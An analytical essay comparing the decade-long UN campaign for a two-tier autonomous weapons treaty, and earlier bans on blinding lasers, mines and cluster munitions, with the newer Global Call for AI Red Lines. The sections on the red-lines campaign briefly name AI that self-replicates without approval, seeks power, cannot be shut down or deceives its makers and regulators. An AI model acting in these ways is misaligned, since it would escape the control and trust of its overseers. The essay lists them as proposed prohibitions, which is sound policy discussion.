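# Applying the autonomous weapons prohibition strategy to international AI red lines

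## Autonomous weapons talks and the campaign for AI red lines

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations and a growing number of governments have sought a treaty on such weapons. Most of them came to favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others. A newer campaign asks governments for AI red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an international agreement would forbid in all circumstances. Proposed red lines include AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and AI that nobody can shut down. The weapons campaign is an obvious precedent for such an agreement, because its members have spent more than a decade asking the same governments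 for similar prohibitions.

### What an autonomous weapon is

Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts landmines as weapons with autonomous functions, since nobody has to fire them once they are armed. The category also includes missile defence and sentry systems that detect and engage targets by themselves, and some loitering munitions, which are flying bombs that wait over an area until an operator on the ground or an onboard sensor finds a target. The first loitering munitions date from the 1980s. All of these weapons can work by following fixed rules, without AI. Adding AI lets a weapon adapt its behaviour to changing circumstances, which also makes that behaviour harder to predict.

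In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the law of war, centres its case on that uncertainty, arguing that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

Diplomats argued for years over how to define lethal autonomous weapons. The working definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on the subject, covers any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target parameters in advance, or if it destroys only objects, despite the word "lethal". This definition covers a good deal of equipment that armies already own and regard as ordinary, which is one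 reason they were never likely to support a ban on the whole category.

### The law of war and the UN weapons convention

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed forces may fight. It imposes three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is. IHL also outlaws weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering.

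These rules apply whatever the technology. Under the rolling text, IHL places obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. This is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons because proportionality requires a judgement about a particular place at a particular moment, and the weapon may strike hours after the last person who could have made that judgement has given up control of it.

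States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which they adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that harm civilians indiscriminately or make combatants suffer needlessly. The convention itself is mostly a framework; as UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains, the prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States join the protocols separately. In July 2023, when the convention had 126 parties, 119 of them had joined the protocol on fragments but only 97 had joined the one on explosive remnants. The convention's total has since risen to 128, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Any party may propose a protocol on a new type of weapon, so a CCW treaty on autonomous weapons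 would be its sixth protocol.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts possible elements of an instrument and makes recommendations. Non-parties, international organisations and campaigners may attend its meetings. The Review Conference, which meets about every five years, can give the GGE a new mandate. Much of the political dispute is about the wording of that mandate, because a negotiating mandate commits states to drafting an agreement, whereas a discussion mandate only requires them to keep meeting. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objecting state can block either type of mandate.

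### From the 2012 campaign to the 2026 mandate

The campaigners organised before the diplomats did. According to Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning*, seven organisations agreed to form a steering committee at a meeting in New York in October 2012. They included Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which a group of academic experts had founded in 2009. A month later, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against "killer robots", and the campaign went public in April 2013. It argued that a ban had to come before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine" made the weapons unstoppable, Human Rights Watch (2013) reported. That spring, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended moratoriums on developing and using the weapons.

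The campaign's demand has since changed. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page now describes a coalition of more than 300 organisations that wants a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, and the ICRC states that the aim is not to ban all of them.

Governments moved quickly at first. In November 2013, seven months after the launch, the CCW's parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The fifth Review Conference then created the GGE, which first met in November 2017, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

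The talks then slowed. By 2018 the group was considering four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, or no new legal measures. It adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019 without choosing among the four. In 2021 it could not agree on how to write up its discussions.

Pressure grew outside the CCW. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding two-tier instrument by 2026. *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* (2025) records that 161 states voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly in November 2024, and three voted against. The parties to the CCW had meanwhile given the GGE a more specific task for 2024 and 2025, later extended to 2026. It was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its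 nature".

That last phrase is awkward but probably indispensable. It let governments work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty, since each could believe that the result would serve its own purpose. The group met in formal session for 30 days and finished overnight on 4–5 September 2026. In November the seventh Review Conference gave it a new mandate to draw up an instrument, again leaving open whether the instrument will be binding.

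### Agreement on the text, disagreement on binding law

These thirteen years look like a slow but steady success for the two-tier idea, but like a failure when judged by progress toward binding law.

States have made considerable progress on the idea. No government blocked the September report, which describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that lawful use requires human control and judgement, and combines prohibitions with measures to limit risk. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations but complained that Russia, the United States and others had watered it down. The report lost references to the weapons' design and development, a mention of ethical considerations, and the terms "predictability" and "explainability".

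Still, the consensus may mean less than it appears to. The core prohibition in the 2025 draft covers weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, and the law already forbids their use. The GGE reached nearly the same conclusion in 2019. Türkiye joined the September consensus but stated, according to a United Nations transcript, that the passages on human control create no new legal standards. A government can accept a text on those terms while giving up almost nothing.

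Binding law would be the first step to constrain states, and support for it is real but partial. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Of these, 70 are CCW parties, a record and about 55 per cent of the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

Delegations disagreed about what should follow the September report when they met a few days later to prepare the Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing and that the agreed elements should become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that the GGE should remain a place for discussion. Britain and China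 praised the outcome and asked for a new mandate, but did not call for a binding treaty. Türkiye had gone further, rejecting any use of the group's work as a step towards one.

So the November result was no surprise. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

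### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The campaign for AI red lines has different origins from the autonomous weapons talks. Scientists, many of whom build AI themselves, wrote its first prominent text. In October 2023 the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, together with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, started a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings so far, the latest in London in 2026.

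The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sets five red lines: no AI system should replicate or improve itself without approval, seek power, assist in developing weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers or regulators about any of these. The statement also outlines an enforcement scheme in which governments would register large AI models and training runs, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and access to global markets would depend on national rules passing an international audit.

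The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, UK government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, although the newsletter notes that this did not commit either company to anything. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Enthusiasm at a private meeting is weak evidence of what a government would sign, but it does show that Chinese officials were willing to discuss the subject with foreign scientists.

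Eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the AI governance organisation The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the call. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), claimed support from more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. Those numbers have since grown to over 300 and over 90.

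The signatories extend well beyond computer science and include Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not. It also reported considerable overlap with the scientists behind the earlier statement, and expressed doubt that the Call would change much while the US government opposed international rules of this kind.

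The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines "operational" and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". It gives examples of possible lines but leaves the choice and exact definition to scientists and diplomats.

One of those examples is a ban on using weapons to kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. The organisers say autonomous weapons were also among six areas of concern that came up at every workshop they held after the launch. The two causes therefore overlap in subject, but none of the twelve organisations on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots appears in the Call's list of signatories. The Beijing statement leaves out autonomous weapons.

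Governments have discussed a red line on autonomous weapons since 2014. They have a draft text, and a majority of the relevant treaty's parties support negotiations, but they still have not agreed to make the line law. This is awkward for the organisers of the newer AI red lines campaign, who include it on their own list and describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree.

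Some of the obstacles the weapons campaign faced may be specific to weapons, since armies want these systems and many already have some. Others, such as a forum in which any participant can veto a decision, could hinder an agreement on AI just as much. The weapons campaign also gained things the red-lines campaign would benefit from, including an official forum within months of its launch. Which parts of the weapons campaign's strategy can the red-lines campaign use, and which failed for reasons that would recur?

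## How the two-tier approach sorts weapons

The two-tier approach applies only to autonomous weapons. If a weapon has a feature that makes it unacceptable however carefully an army uses it, it goes into the prohibited tier. All other autonomous weapons go into the regulated tier, which lets armies use them within limits on what they attack, for how long and over what area.

Most governments and campaigners accept this order of questions. They disagree about which feature should put a weapon in the prohibited tier, and the choice greatly affects how many weapons are prohibited.

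### Which weapons the rule covers

The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps much of the rolling text's broad definition and applies it to any system capable of finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target by itself. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegations shortly before they adopted the passage to read it as referring to what a system can do, not what its designers intended or what its main function is. A navy therefore cannot take a gun out of the category by describing it as defensive.

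The category excludes attacks in which people have already picked a specific target or group of targets. Norway's delegate gave examples, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier that week. A weapon sent after one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate falls outside the category, as does one sent after a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. A weapon sent to look for enemy vehicles in general falls inside it, because the machine selects which vehicles to hit.

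The exception excludes many ordinary guided missiles from both tiers. It also seems to exclude a drone that hunts one named person by facial recognition, since a human chose the target. IHL would still govern that attack.

Delegations disagreed over whether choosing the target should be enough for the exception to apply. Some wanted to require that the attackers had also decided the moment or circumstances of the engagement. China objected that armies have had passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance exactly when one will go off. Requiring a known moment would reclassify many non-autonomous weapons as autonomous.

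It is also unclear which components the category includes. Earlier drafts covered weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted report covers components "operating together". The chair considered the two phrases equivalent, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts that they are. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old phrase excluded the station. The new phrase is looser, and in a network of sensors and software, the combination that finds and attacks a target may change from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that states might have to conduct weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon, and that it is unclear whether anyone intended this.

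### What puts a weapon in the prohibited tier

The narrowest version of the approach uses IHL as the test. Its fullest statement is the GGE on LAWS's rolling text of December 2025, whose main prohibition covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. A government lawyer applying it would ask whether a military could use the weapon lawfully in any setting. This test is very easy to pass, because even a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer might still be lawful against a warship with no civilians nearby.

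The same text also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of the attack. This rule would forbid using the crude machine over a town, but the weapon itself would remain legal, and an army could keep it for use in other circumstances.

The December draft also included a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that are incapable of lawful use, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Critics replied that the draft left out that treaty's reporting duties, and that it made little sense to let armies keep weapons that IHL had already outlawed. The chair removed the whole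 paragraph from the draft of 3 September 2026. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

The ICRC's version keeps the IHL test and also prohibits autonomous weapons that target people directly and unpredictable ones, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. States could not develop or use a system that reacts to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or one whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect.

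The ICRC's argument for this ban is mainly that a person's legal status can change quickly. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon would have to detect that change, whereas a tank remains a military object. The ICRC finds it hard to think of realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons once armies had developed them.

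Russia takes nearly the opposite view. Its delegate told the UN meeting that prepared for the Review Conference that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. If so, a ban on targeting people could rule out some weapons that would do less harm than soldiers. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of recent years have not produced better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair response to the promises arms makers have made so far, but it does not settle what future weapons could do. The ICRC's argument about proliferation is stronger, because it would apply even if the weapon worked perfectly in the hands of a disciplined army.

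Campaigners instead sort weapons by whether they are under meaningful human control. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, writing in Just Security (2023), explains that many countries and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without such control, and to regulate the rest so that they operate only with it. For control to be meaningful, the system must be understandable and predictable, and its users must limit where and for how long it operates. Civil society groups also want to prohibit weapons that target people, as does the ICRC.

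Meaningful human control depends on the combination of the weapon, its users and the setting. This makes the test flexible but harder to apply to a weapon in storage, since the same weapon might pass or fail depending on how someone plans to use it.

Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compared earlier treaties and found that a ban does not need a clearly defined class of weapons. States disagree on this point. India has argued that they must first agree what they are regulating, while Pakistan and Palestine reply that autonomy is a capability that armies can add to existing weapons. States have based earlier prohibitions on a weapon's physical description, as with chemical weapons, but also on a function (exploding when a person comes near), an effect (permanent blindness) or a use (dropping incendiary weapons from the air on concentrations of civilians).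 Bruun thinks functions are the most promising basis for prohibiting autonomous weapons. Self-replication is also a function, so states could forbid it in AI without first agreeing which systems are dangerous.

Bruun also found that prohibitions can go beyond IHL if states want them to. States restricted anti-personnel mines partly because they considered them inhumane. But governments' views of a weapon's military usefulness seem to have mattered most, and the CCW's outright prohibitions mostly cover weapons that no army much wanted. The ICRC and the campaign are asking for something harder, because armies want some of the weapons that their proposals would prohibit.

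### The limits in the regulated tier

A weapon that escapes prohibition still comes with conditions. In the rolling text of December 2025 the central condition was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and most of the others explain how to achieve it:

- Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration of the operation, the area it covers and the number of attacks that the weapon can make by itself.
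- A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a human should assess the legal obligations.
- The system should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that disables or destroys it.

Other conditions apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. States should review whether it is lawful, and do so again after any modification that significantly affects how it selects and attacks targets. They should test it, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators to understand what it can and cannot do. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If something goes wrong, they must have a way to investigate.

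None of this requires a person to watch the weapon throughout an attack. In September 2026 Singapore's delegate cited air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully, according to another United Nations transcript. The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. IHL does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, and they can do much of that beforehand by deciding where, when and against what it may operate.

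The limits are not numerical, and the ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the draft did not specify a maximum area or time. Delegations also disagreed about whether an army must observe every limit. The ICRC considered all of them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. On that reading, a commander could lawfully leave out a limit that seemed unsuited to the circumstances, which would make the regulated tier much weaker than the list suggests. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

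The ICRC wants to tighten one of the limits by restoring a restriction from earlier versions of the rolling text, which would let autonomous weapons target only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Its working paper contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

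### How the wording changed between 2019 and 2026

The GGE's 2019 guiding principles have no prohibited tier. They affirm that humans remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that states must determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon. The group's 2019 report stated separately that nobody may use a weapon incapable of lawful use.

In 2023 the group repeated that conclusion. It also agreed that states should limit the weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations, and should train the people who operate them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group's report therefore outlined both tiers, although the draft had been more ambitious. Docherty describes the language becoming steadily weaker during a final night of negotiation that went on past midnight.

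The rolling text, which the chair introduced in 2024, filled in the outline. Its most disputed phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson reports that in the December 2025 version the chair moved this phrase from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move touches on the main legal dispute, which is whether human control is already part of IHL and so binds every state now, or is a new obligation that a state can refuse.

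*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered this wording insufficient. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether the safeguards were adequate for this century, and that it did not matter whether the disputed words already appeared in international humanitarian law.

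The September compromise reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer clearly describes "control". Israel's delegate had objected that the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human control is only one kind of control an army may need. A software limit that keeps a drone inside a certain area would presumably be another. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

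Other late changes removed elements that the stricter versions would need. Besides "predictability" and "explainability", the adopted report dropped "reliability" and "traceability". The ICRC's test for an unpredictable weapon depends on some of those terms. Human Rights Watch adds that the report's scope was narrowed from all of international law to IHL alone. By the chair's account, the report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A future negotiator could build a good deal on that requirement, but would have to get the details restored.

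### Four weapons under the three versions

The table below shows how the versions differ on four weapons. No court or treaty body has ruled on these weapons, so the results come from applying each version's wording. The IHL-only column uses the rolling text of December 2025.

| Weapon | IHL-only version | ICRC version | Campaign's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Regulated. The crew can anticipate and limit its effects. | Regulated. A missile is a military objective by nature. | Regulated, if the crew understands the gun and restricts when and where it fires. |
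| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Regulated, but unlawful to use where commanders cannot anticipate and limit its effects. | Regulated, with limits on area and duration. Military radars are objectives by nature. | Regulated for a short search of a known area. Probably prohibited for a long search of a wide one. |
| Drone that attacks people matching a profile over a city | Not prohibited as a type. Unlawful to use if commanders cannot anticipate and limit its effects there. | Prohibited in all circumstances, because it targets people. | Prohibited, because it targets people and probably also for lack of meaningful human control. |
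| System that changes its own target profile in the field | Not prohibited as a type. States should prevent significant changes without human intervention. | Prohibited if users cannot predict what it will attack, which is likely. | Prohibited, because its users no longer determine what it attacks. |

All three versions leave the ship's gun in service, which matters because navies would not give it up. The radar-hunting munition is a harder case because a radar that stands alone at launch may have an ambulance parked beside it two hours later. The IHL-only and ICRC versions respond by restricting the flight, whereas the campaign's version could move the weapon into the prohibited tier if the flight is long enough.

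The IHL-only version and the ICRC's ban differ most on the drone over the city. Under the IHL-only version, the result depends on how well the drone tells fighters from civilians, and the government that owns the drone will usually judge that. The government could claim that the drone's target profile matches only people who carry rifles and fire at its troops, which outsiders would find difficult to disprove without access to the software. The ICRC's ban avoids this dispute because the drone's accuracy doesn't affect the result. This makes the ban easier to apply, but it also prohibits accurate drones.

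The difficulty with the self-adjusting system is deciding what counts as a change. Human Rights Watch understood the draft to mean that only a human could change the system's targets and mission parameters. Türkiye recorded a more permissive reading, under which a system may act autonomously within parameters that a person authorised earlier, including to protect itself and to navigate. Almost any reading would allow a system to pick a new route. But the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, at least, would not accept a system that starts with missile launchers as its targets and adds lorries because the two often travel together. Cases in between depend on what "significant" means in the December draft, and Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete the same qualifier from the rule on reviewing modified weapons.

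### Does the IHL-only version add anything?

One objection to the IHL-only version is that it forbids what is already illegal. Docherty made this point about the 2023 conclusions, which in essence declared it unlawful to use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. Docherty called this "a true but rather obvious statement".

Some governments that oppose a treaty agree, and welcome this. When Türkiye joined the September consensus, it put on record that "must" in the report refers only to obligations states already have, and that these apply to each state only as far as it has accepted them. It also said it did not acknowledge the wording as settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they had joined. The deletion of the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling strengthens the objection, since a ban on making a weapon would have gone further than a ban on using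 it.

The best reply is that the duty to take "feasible precautions" needs interpretation. No government disputes the duty, but Bruun points out that it is unclear what it requires of somebody who uses an autonomous weapon. Earlier treaties settled the same kind of question for other weapons. The CCW's amended protocol on mines has rules for marking, fencing and clearing mined areas, and its protocol on blinding lasers specifies that the precautions include training the armed forces. Those rules gave commanders definite steps to take. Austria wants a shared text on autonomous weapons for this reason, and warned the Review Conference's preparatory meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

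A shared text would be most useful in national weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Reviewers now have to decide for themselves what "indiscriminate" means for a munition that searches for three hours. With the rolling text, they could ask whether the design lets a commander cap the search time and the number of attacks, whether the software can change its own targets, and whether anyone has tested the weapon in realistic conditions. If the design failed one of these checks, the engineers would know what to fix. Reviewers in other countries would ask the same questions, even if some were more lenient. The ICRC argues that clear rules would also help developers avoid costly redesigns.

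This reply is convincing for the regulated tier, but it does little for the prohibited one. Reviewers can use a list of limits as a method, but they learn nothing from being told that unlawful weapons are unlawful. Almost all the new content in the IHL-only version is therefore in the limits. Campaigners for AI red lines should be wary of copying that version, because they are mainly asking for prohibitions.

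Even for the regulated tier, the benefit depends on how specific the text is and whether governments interpret it the same way. The September report is less specific than the drafts before it. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said each country should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Russia went further and said states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. This would preserve the differences in interpretation that Austria wants a shared text to remove.

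## The earlier bans on which the autonomous weapons strategy was modelled

The people who started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already won similar campaigns. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign in its early years, had worked on the treaties against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. He had also chaired the coalitions behind the last two. Goose described the new campaign as modelled on those three successes in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ethik und Militär, 2014).

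The laser ban suggested that states could prohibit a weapon before anyone used it widely. The other two bans suggested that if states could not agree within the CCW, willing governments could write a treaty outside it without the great powers. The autonomous weapons campaign took its strategy from these bans, so its record since 2013 shows what can happen when people apply a strategy to a different technology, as the organisers of AI red lines would be doing again.

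### Blinding lasers, 1995

Sweden and Switzerland proposed banning the use of lasers against people at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an inside account from the ICRC's legal division. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, and the few that wanted them opposed the wording. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that a blinded soldier was better off than a dead one, so the third meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries.

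Governments called the CCW's first Review Conference to deal with mines, and they considered a protocol on lasers only because Sweden kept pressing for it. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported the protocol and only the United States opposed it.

Then two products came close to sale. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser whose sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the ban, because officials could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant prospect and could see how quickly they would spread. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks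 before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would support negotiations and prohibit lasers designed to blind.

States adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. A few of the most interested governments had agreed on the main wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only version possible. The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol bans only the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their range-finders and targeting lasers, even though these might blind someone by accident. When the protocol took effect in 1998, the ICRC pointed out that it was the first ban on a weapon before its deployment since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

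Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, sent to CCW delegates in November 2015, offered this protocol as the model for a ban on autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed that same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. Crootof (2015) lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, among them that the weapon is ineffective, that armies have other means to the same end, and that outsiders can identify violations. Crootof thought only one of the twelve, an active civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Most of them favoured the laser ban, because armies gave up little. They could still dazzle enemies temporarily and use lasers to kill. Crootof calls the distinction between killing and permanently blinding morally bizarre but explicable.

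Human Rights Watch had acknowledged some of these differences. It accepted that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that would not have transformed warfare, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might, and it concluded that this made a ban even more urgent. That may be true, but governments will also be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform warfare. As Crootof pointed out, the organisation's reply does not address this.

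### Mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008

The main task of the 1995 Review Conference was to strengthen the rules on mines. SIPRI records that the conference adopted the laser protocol but could not agree on stronger mine rules. The parties amended the mines protocol the following year, tightening the restrictions without banning mines.

By then the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations had founded in 1992, was growing into a network of more than a thousand. It had extensive evidence of the harm mines caused, including casualty data from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs. Diana, Princess of Wales, visited partly cleared sites in Angola and Bosnia. The campaign also challenged the military case for mines, citing studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of conflicts.

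Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then launched the Ottawa process, a negotiation outside the CCW. Its rules made obstruction difficult. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, while others could observe, and a two-thirds majority could make decisions. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text. After 14 months, in December 1997, governments signed a convention that prohibits using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines.

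The ban on cluster munitions followed a similar path. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like mines. Sweden presented a declaration on cluster munitions at the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, but only 25 states supported it. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo anyway, despite fears that too few would come. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* traces the later meetings through Lima, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin, where the talks ended in 2008. The United States, China and Russia, all major producers, took no part. Britain, France and Germany took part, although they were among the biggest users, producers and stockpilers.

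Supporters of these treaties argue that the stigma restrains even governments that never join. There is some evidence for this, since the United States used cluster munitions only once in the decade after its 2003 invasion of Iraq, in Yemen in 2009. More recent evidence is less encouraging. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 states bound by the mine treaty, but also reported extensive mine use by Russia and Myanmar, which are not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in mid-2025 that they were leaving the mine treaty, and Ukraine announced that it would suspend its obligations until its war with Russia ends, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty that March, according to ReliefWeb. In December 2025 the US defence secretary ordered a new policy to allow wider American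 use of mines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

The five states that left the mine ban all border Russia, and they left when they came to think they might need mines. This suggests that the ban depended more than its supporters hoped on governments believing that mines were of little use. Governments have never held that belief about autonomous weapons, so the campaign to ban them lacked this advantage.

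### Why the borrowed strategy was a poor fit

The most systematic comparison is a 2020 study by the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, which compares the autonomous weapons campaign with the campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Campaigners and diplomats often cite both as parallels. States banned blinding lasers inside the CCW and anti-personnel mines outside it, so the two campaigns show different routes to success.

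Rosert and Sauer looked for three sets of conditions:

- Issue-related conditions concern how campaigners describe the problem. The message should be simple, concrete and emotional, and should build on a rule that governments already accept.
- Actor-related conditions concern the people involved. Campaigners need influential organisations on their side, a coalition with sympathetic governments, public pressure and enough expertise to persuade officials.
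- Institution-related conditions concern the forum. Campaigners can choose a favourable one, try to change its rules, or move to another.

The autonomous weapons campaign did well on the actor-related conditions. By May 2020 it included 160 organisations in 66 countries, and governments almost unanimously credited civil society with putting the subject on the UN's arms control agenda. Rosert and Sauer thought this part of the older strategy had transferred successfully.

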